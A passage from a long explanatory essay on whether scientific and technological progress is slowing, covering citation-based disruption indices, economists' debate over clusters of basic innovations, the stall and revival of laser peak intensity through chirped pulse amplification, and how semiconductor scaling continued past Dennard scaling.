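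Petersen and colleagues also compared two formats of article in the journal PNAS, which began publishing some longer, online-only articles in 2011. These had 57 references on average instead of 41. Their scores were closer to zero, and the extra references explained the whole difference. After Petersen and colleagues adjusted for references, citations and team size in a sample of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, the trend over time was no bigger than noise.

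However, that sample starts late, and the steepest declines in the larger studies come before 1990. Park and colleagues also recalculated the index without R and still found a decline, but found none in networks with randomly rearranged citations. Dropping R removes most but not all of the inflation, because longer reference lists also increase B.

### Does the index find breakthroughs?

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies that looked for the same decline elsewhere, and the large majority found one. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, and many of the studies apply versions of the same index to the same few databases, so the findings are far from independent. The studies that don't use citations are more useful. One analyzed the text of US patents and found that their disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its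 peak by 2010. Others reported declines in car models and mobile phones, although a company's first phone will look disruptive by almost any such measure because it has no predecessors. Research on AI is among the exceptions. One study found that it became more disruptive after 2014, but another found that AI patents became less so.

A high score also may not mean a breakthrough. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, pointed out that a paper can score 0.33 based on three later papers. They also ranked countries by their share of papers with positive scores, using data from another study that used the index. Iraq came first with 57.5 percent and Nigeria second with 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. Small research systems may score highly because their authors cite differently, for example by replacing international references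 with local ones.

*Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked researchers in Norway whether their own papers were groundbreaking. The researchers called 27 percent of 1,214 papers groundbreaking, and these had slightly lower disruption scores on average than the rest. People are not neutral judges of their own work, but the study compared papers by the same author, which removes differences in modesty. It also cites an analysis of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year. About 77 percent of them answered a known question in line with existing theory, and only 11 percent challenged earlier literature. If most breakthroughs are like that, an index that measures whether papers displace earlier work will miss them.

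Better indices may not settle the question soon. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) tested a range of indices against five criteria, and none met all five. Every index that met one of the paper's two main benchmarks showed disruption rising over time.

### Founding papers and tools

A paper can score as disruptive for reasons other than replacing its predecessors. Someone who uses a piece of statistical software may cite the paper that describes it and nothing that paper cites. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, separated such uses by looking at what else each citing paper cites. A citation to our crystal paper counts as foundational if the citing paper mostly cites other work that built on the crystal paper, and as extensional if it mostly cites the crystal paper's own sources. If it cites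 neither, the citation counts as a generalisation, meaning that the crystal paper serves as a tool or as background. The average shares, from 23 million works, changed as follows:

| Type of citation | 1950 | 1990 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Extensional | 54% | 79% | 60% |
| Generalisation | 34% | 16% | 36% |

The disruption index correlates with the generalisation share at 0.37 and with the foundational share at only 0.05, which suggests that much of what it measures is papers that other people use as tools. Fang and Evans argue that innovation has moved from within fields to exchanges between them. The rise since 1990 fits that, but the measure counts a passing mention the same as a citation that reflects a real exchange. The foundational share fell, mostly before 1990, which is the best support here for the view that fields produce fewer founding papers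 relative to their size.

### Averages and totals

The average disruptiveness of papers can fall while the number of breakthroughs stays the same. Among the 41 million papers in one study that Wu and colleagues list, the share with positive disruption scores fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable. Chu and Evans's figures show a similar pattern across fields. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 8.8 percent of papers rank in the top 5 percent for disruption, compared with 0.6 percent in fields with 100,000. The larger field therefore has more breakthroughs a year, 600 compared with 88, but far fewer per paper published.

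Taken at face value, these scores show a steady number of breakthroughs from ever more papers, which Kortum's fixed-pool model predicts when research grows exponentially. Much the same pattern would appear if breakthroughs were as hard to find as before and the extra papers were mostly routine work that universities reward.

Paper counts measure effort more reliably than discovery. They show that interest in many narrow topics declines over decades, though some topics avoid this, often ones that become useful elsewhere. They don't show whether the remaining researchers are making progress. The usual version of the CD index, a citation-based score, needs five years of later papers, so at the end of 2026 the newest papers with a full score date from 2021. The text-based measures discussed in *Citations Are Late* (2026) are available as soon as a paper comes out.

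## Do major innovations come in clusters?

Economists have mostly looked for clusters in the dates of innovations rather than in citations. They list the major innovations of the past two or three centuries, which they usually call "basic" or "radical" innovations, date each one from its first commercial success, and check whether the dates bunch together.

The debate goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *Business Cycles* (1939), he divided the history of industrial capitalism into waves of faster and slower growth, each lasting about fifty years. He linked every upswing to new industries started by radical innovations, such as the railways in the wave he dated from 1843. Simon Kuznets, reviewing the book a year later, objected that the theory needed radical innovations to cluster, and that Schumpeter had shown neither that they did nor why they should (Kleinknecht, 1987, *Are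 there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*).

In *Long Waves*, Silverberg (2003) argues that later studies tested a claim Schumpeter never made. Schumpeter described a radical innovation that attracts a swarm of imitators, improvements and related inventions. This doesn't imply that unrelated radical innovations arrive at about the same time. Railway building, for example, led people to expand iron production, look for cheaper steel and build telegraph lines. It would be much more surprising if a new vaccine, a new fertiliser and a new engine regularly appeared together.

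Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, favoured the view that major innovations are parts of larger transformations rather than independent events. Steel, petrol and the internal-combustion engine together made the car possible, so a list of major innovations that includes all four contains a cluster, but its members are closely connected.

### Do depressions trigger innovation?

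In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch concluded that basic innovations cluster in the depths of depressions, as in the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that firms avoid risky ideas while their existing products earn enough, and have little choice but to try something new when profits fall. Mensch also found that inventions were spread more randomly than innovations, which fits his theory, since people may have ideas at any time while firms wait to use them.

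But innovation may influence the economy, rather than the reverse. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert found that a measure of innovation had almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same years but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. They also simulated an economy in which innovations arrived at random, at a constant average rate, and it still went through long swings of roughly 40 to 60 years. So even if the economy moves in long waves, we can't infer that innovations cluster.

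### Making a list

Mensch took much of his data from a 1958 book on the sources of invention, which was not meant to be a representative sample. Three economists, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete, criticised how he had chosen and dated his cases. Any such list is difficult to compile, because compilers mostly rely on expert opinion to decide which innovations are basic, and the dates can be ambiguous. The steamship, for example, could be dated from the first commercially successful vessel or from the first Atlantic crossing.

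Kleinknecht tried to reduce the effect of personal judgement by pooling three lists of innovations: Mensch's, one by Jacob van Duijn, and one by Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth. He counted an innovation once for each list it appeared on, so that the cases the compilers agreed on would carry more weight. But repeat counting exaggerates clusters. If innovations arrive as a Poisson process averaging two a year, the variance is also two. Counting each innovation twice doubles the average to four but quadruples the variance to eight. That is twice the variance of a Poisson process with the same average, although the innovations arrive just as randomly as before.

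To his credit, Kleinknecht also tested the lists separately. The Haustein and Neuwirth list gave these averages:

| Period | Expected level of innovation | Basic innovations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Low | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | High | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Low | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | High | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | Low | 1.27 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, but the last was not. He found a similar but somewhat weaker pattern in a separate collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents covering 363 items. He found very little sign of waves before the mid-nineteenth century.

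The weak point is the choice of periods. Kleinknecht moved his dates for fast and slow economic growth 12 years earlier, on the theory that innovation leads the economy. Another economist, Solomos Solomou, divided van Duijn's list by Mensch's dates instead and found an almost perfectly random pattern. Any random series has busy and quiet stretches, and someone who can choose the boundaries has a good chance of matching them to a few of those stretches. Kleinknecht got similar results with leads of 10 and 15 years, but these move the boundaries by only two or three years.

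### Testing against chance

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) avoided dividing history into periods. They merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counted each innovation once and used the earlier date where the lists disagreed. The merged list runs from 1764 to 1976 and has zero to eight innovations a year.

They used Poisson regression, which treats the number of innovations in each year as a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose average can change smoothly over time. One version of the model is

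ln μ = a + bt + ct²

where μ is the expected number of innovations in year t, and the regression estimates a, b and c. The trend matters because the rate rose by something like 0.5 to 1 percent a year, and a rising rate makes the counts vary more even if nothing clusters. When de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a simpler trend to the same list, the rate rose from about 0.3 a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976. If we ignored that rise, the variance of the counts would be about 40 percent larger than their average, even with purely random arrivals.

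Silverberg and Verspagen found that the counts were still overdispersed after they allowed for the trend. A better model was the negative binomial, in which the rate itself varies randomly from year to year around the trend. Its variance is

μ + μ²/r

where a smaller r means a more erratic rate. If the average is 2 and the variance is 4, r is 2. The chance of a year with no innovations is then (r/(r + μ))^r, or (2/4)², which is 25 percent. Under a Poisson distribution with the same average, it is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent.

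| Innovations in a year | Poisson, variance 2 | Negative binomial, variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| 3 or 4 | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 10.9% |

Both columns average two innovations a year, but the negative binomial produces more empty years and more very busy ones.

The two economists then tested for two stronger kinds of clustering, in which busy years recur at regular intervals or a busy year makes the following years busier. They found evidence of neither. The data supported only overdispersion, the weakest of their hypotheses, and they concluded that those who saw clusters of innovations behind long economic waves had claimed more than the evidence justified. I put less weight on the negative results than on the overdispersion, because with only about one innovation a year on the list, the tests could easily miss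 a weak effect.

The statistics guide *Negative binomial regression* gives two possible causes of overdispersion. The rate may vary for reasons outside the model, such as wars, or one event may make others more likely, as in the urn models of novelties. The two can't be told apart from the counts alone, but if one event triggered others, busy years would probably follow one another, and Silverberg and Verspagen found no sign of that. Some of the variation may also come from the compilers, who, as Kleinknecht acknowledges, may research some periods more carefully than others.

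### Finding cycles in noise

Two years later, using the same list, de Groot and Franses reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Their model adds waves to the trend. For a cycle of C years, it includes the terms

β₁ sin(2πt/C) + β₂ cos(2πt/C)

in the equation for ln μ, where β₁ and β₂ set the height and timing of the wave. They tried 66 cycle lengths one at a time, picked the five around which the fit was best, and put those five into a single model.

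They gave each cycle a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if that cycle did not exist. The p-values were 0.0001 for the 61-year cycle, 0.0046 for 24 years, 0.0082 for 5 years, 0.112 for 13 years and 0.341 for 34 years. The last two are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The other three p-values are too low because the cycles were chosen as the best fits among 66 candidate lengths. These lengths amount to fewer than 66 independent tests, since a 60-year wave and a 61-year wave are almost identical over two centuries. If they amount to 25, for example, pure noise would produce at least one p-value below 0.01 about 22 percent of the time.

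The model also assumes that the variance equals the average, which Silverberg and Verspagen had found to be false for this list. If the variance is 1.5 times the average, the p-value for the 24-year cycle rises to about 0.03, and the best of 25 tries on noise would do at least that well about half the time. The p-value for the 61-year cycle rises to about 0.002, which the best of 25 tries on noise would match about 5 percent of the time. This result is borderline, and 213 years contain only three and a half such cycles.

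Two of the same economists later worked on this problem. In *Testing for harmonic regressors*, Franses, de Groot and Legerstee (2009) point out that the standard test doesn't apply when the cycle length has been estimated from the data, and they calculate new thresholds for that case.

The cycles also fit the economic theory poorly. Between 1750 and 1850, low points in innovation coincided with low points in the economic long wave. From 1883 onwards, peaks in innovation coincided with them instead, as Mensch would expect. De Groot and Franses acknowledged that they couldn't tell which pattern would prevail. If we extend their 61-year cycle beyond the data, it peaks around 2002 and reaches its next low around 2032. With so few past cycles, I wouldn't use it to predict a shortage of breakthroughs.

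### Evidence from patent text

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) uses computers rather than a committee of experts to find breakthroughs among US patents back to 1840. It classes a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that the patent introduced something new and that others built on it. Text is especially useful for the early period because the US patent office didn't record citations consistently until after 1947, according to the American Economic Association.

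Their index of breakthroughs surges in the 1880s, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980. The first two surges roughly match the busy periods that Mensch and Kleinknecht identified using lists. The third matches Kleinknecht's 1987 prediction of an upsurge of radical innovations in the 1980s and 1990s. This is the best evidence for long waves in the debate, because nobody picked the patents by hand.

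However, three surges provide only two intervals, too few to establish a cycle. Each surge was also concentrated in a few industries: electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. A major discovery in electricity could lead to dozens of patents that each pass the test, because later inventors build on all of them. The surges are therefore much better evidence for Schumpeter's swarms of related work than for the bunching of unrelated breakthroughs.

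Some economists still defend the stronger claim. Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006) reexamined several lists of innovations in *Who was right?* and argued for reviving Schumpeter's idea of clusters. Their conclusion is compatible with overdispersion, but a forecaster would also need to know when the next cluster will come.

### What clustering does to a forecast

Clustering changes a forecast even if nobody can predict the clusters. Under a Poisson process, the field with four breakthroughs in forty years has a 39 percent chance of at least one more in the next five years. Suppose instead that the field alternates between active periods, with 0.2 breakthroughs a year, and dormant periods with none, and spends half its time in each. The long-run average is still 0.1 a year. If its current state lasts the full five years, the chance of a breakthrough is 63 percent if the field is active and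 zero if it is dormant. A forecaster who thinks the two states are equally likely should therefore put the chance at 32 percent.

| Chance over the next five years | Steady rate | Active or dormant, state unknown | Known to be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 61% | 68% | 37% |
| Exactly one | 30% | 18% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 13% | 26% |

Someone who doesn't know whether the field is in an active period should lower the chance of at least one breakthrough from 39 to 32 percent and raise the chance of several. The expected number is still half a breakthrough, but the forecast is more uncertain. Someone who knew the field was in an active period would put the chance of at least one at 63 percent.

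A recent breakthrough is evidence that a field is still active, but only if active periods last. Silverberg and Verspagen found no such persistence in the innovation lists. They also found no regular interval between breakthroughs, so a long wait isn't a reason to expect one soon. However, the lists mix steam engines with drugs and plastics, and a single field such as machine learning could behave differently, especially if a breakthrough attracts many new researchers.

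## What happened to laser research after 1960?

Lasers are a good single field to follow, because physicists have tracked the same measure of performance, peak intensity, since the 1960s. Intensity is power per unit of area, and peak intensity is the highest value that a laser pulse reaches at its focus. Roughly,

peak intensity = energy / (duration × area)

so a laser can reach a higher intensity with the same energy if its pulse is shorter or its focus is tighter.

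### A fast climb, then a stall

Inside a laser, light bounces between two mirrors through a material whose atoms store energy. The passing light makes the atoms release that energy as more light of the same colour, travelling in the same direction. Maiman's 1960 laser emitted its light in a drawn-out burst. In 1962, Fred McClung and Robert Hellwarth demonstrated Q-switching, which uses a fast shutter to keep the light from building up while the material stores energy, then opens it to release the energy almost at once. Between 1964 and 1966, several groups developed mode-locking, which keeps the many slightly different frequencies a laser can produce in step, so that they reinforce one another only for an instant on each round trip between the mirrors.

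The table shows the effect of duration alone, for a pulse of one millijoule focused on a spot about 0.04 millimetres across.

| Method | Pulse length | Peak power | Intensity, W/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutter (1960) | 1 microsecond | 1 kilowatt | 10⁸ |
| Q-switching (1962) | 1 nanosecond | 1 megawatt | 10¹¹ |
| Mode-locking (1964–66) | 1 picosecond | 1 gigawatt | 10¹⁴ |

Real lasers differed in energy and focus, but the last row matches the pre-1985 ceiling for lasers of reasonable size given in Mourou's Nobel Lecture, *Extreme Light Physics and Application* (2018). The Nobel Committee for Physics, in *Groundbreaking inventions in laser physics* (2018), dates the stall to about 1970–1985. Pulses kept getting shorter in those years, but the number of photons in each hardly rose.

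The power of short pulses was limited by the amplifier, the block of material that adds energy to a pulse after it leaves the first laser. A pulse collects the amplifier's stored energy efficiently only if it already carries enough energy per square centimetre, about 4 joules for the best glass. In a pulse lasting one picosecond, that is 4 × 10¹² watts per square centimetre, but amplifiers could safely handle only about 10⁹. Above that level, the light raises the glass's refractive index where the beam is brightest, so the beam focuses itself, breaks into hot filaments and burns the glass.

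Physicists had two ways around this limit on intensity. They could use dyes instead of glass. Dyes give up their energy to a much weaker pulse, but they store only about a thousandth as much per square centimetre. They could also widen the beam to spread the same power over more glass. That worked, but it led to huge machines that only national laboratories could afford, some of which fired just a few shots a day. Intensity therefore plateaued for ordinary laboratories, but a government with enough money could go higher.

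### Stretch, amplify, compress

Radar engineers had already met this problem. They wanted short pulses with a lot of energy, but their circuits could not handle the peak power, so they stretched each pulse before amplifying it and compressed the echo afterwards. Strickland and Mourou applied this method to light at the University of Rochester in *Compression of Amplified Chirped Optical Pulses* (1985), which cites a Scientific American article for the radar method.

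The trick works because a very short pulse always contains a range of colours. If a device delays blue light more than red, the pulse spreads out, with red at the front and blue at the back. Physicists call such a pulse chirped, because its frequency rises like the pitch of a bird's call. The amplifier then receives the same energy over a much longer time. After amplification, a pair of gratings (surfaces with fine parallel grooves) makes the red light travel further, so the blue catches up and the pulse is short again. In the glass amplifier above, stretching a one-picosecond pulse to four nanoseconds lowers the intensity from 4 × 10¹² to the safe level of 10⁹ watts per square centimetre.

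Strickland and Mourou sent 150-picosecond pulses through 1.4 kilometres of optical fibre, which stretched them to 300 picoseconds. The fibre also widened their range of colours, partly because its refractive index rises with the light's intensity, the same effect that can damage amplifiers. About 100 round trips through the amplifier raised each pulse to 2 millijoules. Gratings then compressed the pulse to 2 picoseconds, losing half its energy.

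The first demonstration produced one millijoule in 2 picoseconds, or half a gigawatt, which was no better than existing lasers could do. It mattered because the energy could now be raised by many orders of magnitude without destroying the amplifier. The group soon replaced the fibre with a second set of gratings, using a design that Oscar Martinez had published for telecommunications. With this design they stretched an 80-femtosecond (0.08-picosecond) pulse a thousandfold and then recovered the original pulse. Tabletop lasers passed a terawatt (a thousand gigawatts) within a few years of the first paper, and in 1999 a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reported the first petawatt (a thousand terawatts).

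All the parts for chirped pulse amplification existed by the late 1970s. Engineers had known the radar method since about the time of the first laser, Edmond Treacy had described the grating compressor in 1969, and low-loss fibre, the newest part, dates from 1970. For at least some of the stall, then, the missing piece was the idea of combining the parts. This looks much like Weitzman's recombination, with ingredients from different fields. The work also depended on outside money, which came from the US government's laser-fusion programme and a group of sponsors that included electricity companies and an oil company.

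### Is intensity stalling again?

| Date | Peak intensity, W/cm² |
|---|---|
| 1970–85, ordinary laboratories | about 10¹⁴ |
| After 1985, tabletop lasers with chirped pulses | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| 2004, University of Michigan | 10²² |
| 2021, Center for Relativistic Laser Science, South Korea | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The figure for tabletop lasers uses Mourou's estimate that the method multiplied intensity by 100,000 to a million. *Highest intensity laser ever* (Cosmos) gives the 2004 result. *Adaptive Optics Spurs Record Laser Intensity* (Optics and Photonics News) reports the 2021 result, which came from focusing a 4-petawatt laser onto a spot 1.1 micrometres wide.

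The record laser intensity rose by a factor of about 2.6 a year from 1985 to 2004, and by about 15 percent a year from 2004 to 2021. The Nobel Committee wrote in 2018 that power and intensity had continued to grow rapidly, which is true of the period as a whole. No known law of physics explains the slowdown after 2004. Light would start to create particles out of empty space at about 10²⁹ watts per square centimetre, and the record is still a million times lower.

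In 2026 a team led from Oxford found a possible way to reach higher intensities. They fired the Gemini laser at a glass target, turning its surface into a plasma that sent back bursts of much shorter wavelength, which focus more tightly. The University of Oxford's *A fifty-part harmony* (2026) puts the intensity at probably more than 10²³, but Physics Today's *Relativistic plasma could boost intensity of petawatt laser* (2026) gives 10²¹ for the experiment and 10²³ only for simulations. The 2021 record is safer to quote because the higher figure is unconfirmed, though Robin Timmis, who led the work, hopes to return to Gemini to confirm it.

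All the figures at this level are uncertain. Khudov, Makarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Fast electrons and high energy photons produced in strong-field ionization of atoms*, expect about 3.5 × 10²² at France's Apollon laser, but nobody knows accurately how much power reaches the target or how small the focus is. Peak power is easier to compare, and it is still rising. A laser in Romania has run at 10 petawatts since 2020, and one in Shanghai has reached 12.8 petawatts (Danson, Gizzi and Hillier 2026, *High Power Laser Science and Engineering Editorial*). A second machine in Shanghai should start at 50 petawatts by the end of 2027.

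### Advances elsewhere

While laser intensity stood still, research that didn't need intense pulses progressed well. The first semiconductor lasers, in 1962, were tiny chips that ran on electric current, but they needed extreme cold and worked only in bursts. In 1970, groups in the Soviet Union and the United States got them to run continuously at room temperature by sandwiching the active layer between two other materials, which confined both the light and the electrons. Also in 1970, Arthur Ashkin at Bell Laboratories used laser beams to hold tiny particles in place, and in 1974 two of his colleagues made pulses shorter than a picosecond.

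Erbium-doped fibre amplifiers came just after the stall, in 1987. They strengthen a signal inside an optical cable, so engineers no longer had to convert it to electricity and back. The optical frequency comb followed in 1999. It uses the evenly spaced frequencies of a mode-locked laser to count the oscillations of light. In 2001, two groups measured pulses shorter than a femtosecond, lasting only hundreds of attoseconds (thousandths of a femtosecond). To make these pulses, intense laser light pulls an electron out of an atom and drives it back, and the collision emits a burst of ultraviolet light short enough to follow the motion of other electrons.

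The table gives fourteen advances that many later researchers built on.

| Year | Advance | Nobel Prize for related work |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | First laser | 1964 |
| 1962 | Q-switching | |
| 1962 | Semiconductor laser | |
| 1964 | Mode-locking | |
| 1966 | Dye laser | |
| 1970 | Semiconductor laser running continuously at room temperature | 2000 |
| 1970 | Optical trapping | 2018 |
| 1974 | Pulses shorter than a picosecond | 1999 (chemistry) |
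| 1982 | Titanium-sapphire laser | |
| 1985 | Chirped pulse amplification | 2018 |
| 1985 | Laser cooling of atoms | 1997 |
| 1987 | Erbium-doped fibre amplifier | |
| 1999 | Optical frequency comb | 2005 |
| 2001 | Attosecond pulses | 2023 |

Work on laser spectroscopy, the study of matter through the exact colours of light it absorbs, was also recognised with a share of the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the field developed through many smaller steps.

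### Do the advances cluster?

The fourteen advances on the list divide by decade, from the 1960s to the 2000s, into 5, 3, 4, 1 and 1. If they had fallen at random over the five decades, the counts would be at least this uneven about a third of the time. Adding an empty 2010s cuts that to roughly one time in seven, but it is too early to judge the 2010s, since the prize for attosecond pulses came 22 years after the work. Choosing the entries also takes judgement, and adding or dropping two or three would change the result. The list is weak evidence of clustering at best, and the busy first decade is the swarm of follow-up work that Schumpeter described.

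Only two of the fourteen advances came during the stall, from 1971 to 1984, when the average rate would give about four. A steady random process would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time, so this isn't good evidence of a lull, but it is some reason not to assume that the rest of the field was doing well.

Nobel Prize dates are a poor guide to when laser research advanced. Three of the laser-related prizes came between 1997 and 2000, for work that began in 1970, 1974 and 1985. The delay between advance and prize ranged from four years for the laser to 48 years for Arthur Ashkin's work.

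Some of these advances clearly made others possible. Chirped pulse amplification and the frequency comb both needed mode-locked lasers, which came 21 and 35 years earlier. The work that led to attosecond pulses relied heavily on chirped pulse amplification, which came 16 years before those pulses. These gaps were so long that the dates of the advances don't bunch together.

### Applications and laser fusion

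Irnee D'Haenens, Maiman's assistant, joked that the laser was a solution looking for a problem, while the Nobel Committee describes rapid growth in the field and its applications. Both descriptions are partly right. Physicists and eye surgeons took up lasers within a couple of years, but lasers reached most other people later, through supermarket barcode scanners from 1974 and compact disc players from 1982. Both arrived during the stall in intensity, and neither needed an intense beam. Chirped pulse amplification also took time to find wide use, but by 2018 about a million patients a year were having eye procedures with femtosecond lasers, by Mourou's count.

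Laser fusion has progressed more slowly than the other major goals. It depends more on energy than on intensity. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 beams heat and crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The Korean laser behind the 2021 record has about nine times NIF's peak power, but a NIF pulse carries more than 20,000 times as much energy.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) first got more energy out of the fuel than the laser had delivered to the target in December 2022, 62 years after Maiman built the first laser. Its best shot, on April 7, 2025, released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). That was still the record in March 2026, when *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) described ignition as repeatable. NIF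 is still a long way from being a power station because its laser system takes in more energy than the fusion releases, as IFPiLM's *Igniting the future* points out.

Damage is again limiting a laser's energy, this time because debris has been harming NIF's final optics. Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the facility had cut its maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while engineers refurbish the worst beamlines. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules, planned for 2032, should allow fusion yields above 30 megajoules. Danson and colleagues list eleven companies pursuing laser fusion.

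### How far one field can support a general claim

Papers on lasers kept pace with physics as a whole, even though laser research looked exhausted in 1984 when judged by peak intensity. The technique that ended the stall came from radar, so a forecaster who read only the laser literature would probably have missed it. This case disproves the claim that a long stall in a field's main measure means the field has run out of discoveries.

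One recovery is far too little evidence to show how often stalls end. Suppose we start by treating every possible share of stalled measures that recover, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. After seeing one recovery, our best estimate rises to 67 percent, but the 95 percent range still runs from 16 to 99 percent. Even that range assumes that we picked the laser at random, but the laser is a standard example largely because it succeeded.

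## How have semiconductors kept improving?

Progress in computer chips never stalled the way it did in laser intensity. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny switches that an electrical signal turns on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled about every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version people now call Moore's law. It is an observation that chip companies have long used as a target.

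Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, which has grown both because transistors shrank and because chips got bigger. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. A large Intel server chip of 2014 had about 5.6 billion on 660 square millimetres. The count grew 2.4 million-fold, almost exactly a doubling every two years, but a factor of about 55 came from the larger chip. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, doubled only about every 2.8 years. Moore's law doesn't cover speed or cost, although for decades both improved along with density.

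### From bipolar to CMOS

The first chips used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. They were fast but ran hot, because the circuits drew current even when idle. Another kind of transistor turns current on and off with a voltage applied to a gate, an electrode on top of a thin insulating layer. In 1963 Frank Wanlass at Fairchild Semiconductor paired two opposite types of these transistors so that one is always off. This design, called CMOS, uses power mainly when switching.

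Early CMOS was slow, so companies first used it where battery life mattered, as in watches. Microprocessors moved to it in the mid-1980s, and IBM's mainframes began to in 1994. IBM's first CMOS mainframes had slower processors than the bipolar machines they replaced, and it took about four years for CMOS models to become faster.

### Dennard scaling and its failure

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink this kind of transistor without overheating the chip. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

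capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the amount of charge the gate holds per volt. Dennard's rule was to reduce the voltage in the same proportion as the dimensions. The table shows one generation, in which every length shrinks to 0.7 of its previous value.

| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
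| Switching frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

Under Dennard's rules, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, ran 40 percent faster and produced no more heat per unit of area. This is why people came to think of Moore's law as a law about speed.

The scaling rules failed around 2005 because transistors leak. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers must also lower its threshold, the gate voltage at which it turns on. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase the current leaking through a switched-off transistor up to tenfold. By then, the insulating layer under the gate was also only about five atoms thick, and electrons were passing through it. Supply voltages therefore stayed near one volt, and running chips faster would have overheated them.

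The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3,800 in 2004, a nearly 240-fold increase. Intel's fastest processor in 2024 reached 6,200, only 1.6 times the 2004 figure. Transistor counts kept doubling after clock speed plateaued, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. This helps only with work that programmers can divide among them.

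### New shapes and shorter wavelengths

Shrinking transistors caused a second kind of leak. A transistor's current flows through a channel between two terminals, and when the terminals are very close together, current can leak through silicon too far below the gate for the gate to control. A FinFET reduces this leak with a channel that stands up like a fin, so the gate can cover three of its sides. Digh Hisamoto and colleagues at Hitachi built an early version in 1989, and Intel began selling chips with fins in 2012.

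Fins eventually leaked current too. The gate-all-around design replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and surrounds each one completely with the gate, which improves control and cuts leakage, according to Tom's Hardware. Toshiba described a transistor with a surrounding gate in 1988, but Samsung didn't start producing gate-all-around chips until 2022. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, followed in late 2025.

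Manufacturers print these small features by projecting a pattern onto the silicon with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. From the early 2000s, the best machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print lines much finer than 40 nanometres, factories had to split a pattern across several exposures, each with its own mask, a kind of stencil. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Hiroo Kinoshita in Japan projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. TSMC first used EUV in volume production in 2019, for its N7+ process, which reduced the number of masks it needed.

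| Change | Limit it eased | First shown | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS | Heat from idle circuits | 1963 | Mid-1980s, in microprocessors |
| FinFET | Leakage below the gate | 1989 | 2012 |
| EUV light | Wavelength too long for fine patterns | Mid-1980s | 2019 |
| Gate-all-around | Leakage through thin fins | 1988 | 2022 |

All four spent more than twenty years in development, so in each case the industry already had a candidate solution when it reached the limit. Laser physicists, by contrast, had the parts for chirped pulse amplification but not the idea. However, the table includes only technologies that succeeded. Companies also spent years on gallium arsenide processors and on printing with X-rays, and neither displaced the mainstream method, so a long-running laboratory project does not guarantee a successor.

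Engineers made these changes by removing barriers from one design, as in the cycle that Ayres described. The changes don't look much like rival technologies replacing one another, since chips with fins or surrounding gates are still CMOS and still mostly silicon.

### Density, cost and speed in 2026

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, collected transistor counts for processors from 1975 to 2025 with colleagues at MIT. Koomey (2026) concludes from these counts in *What's next for computing?* that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

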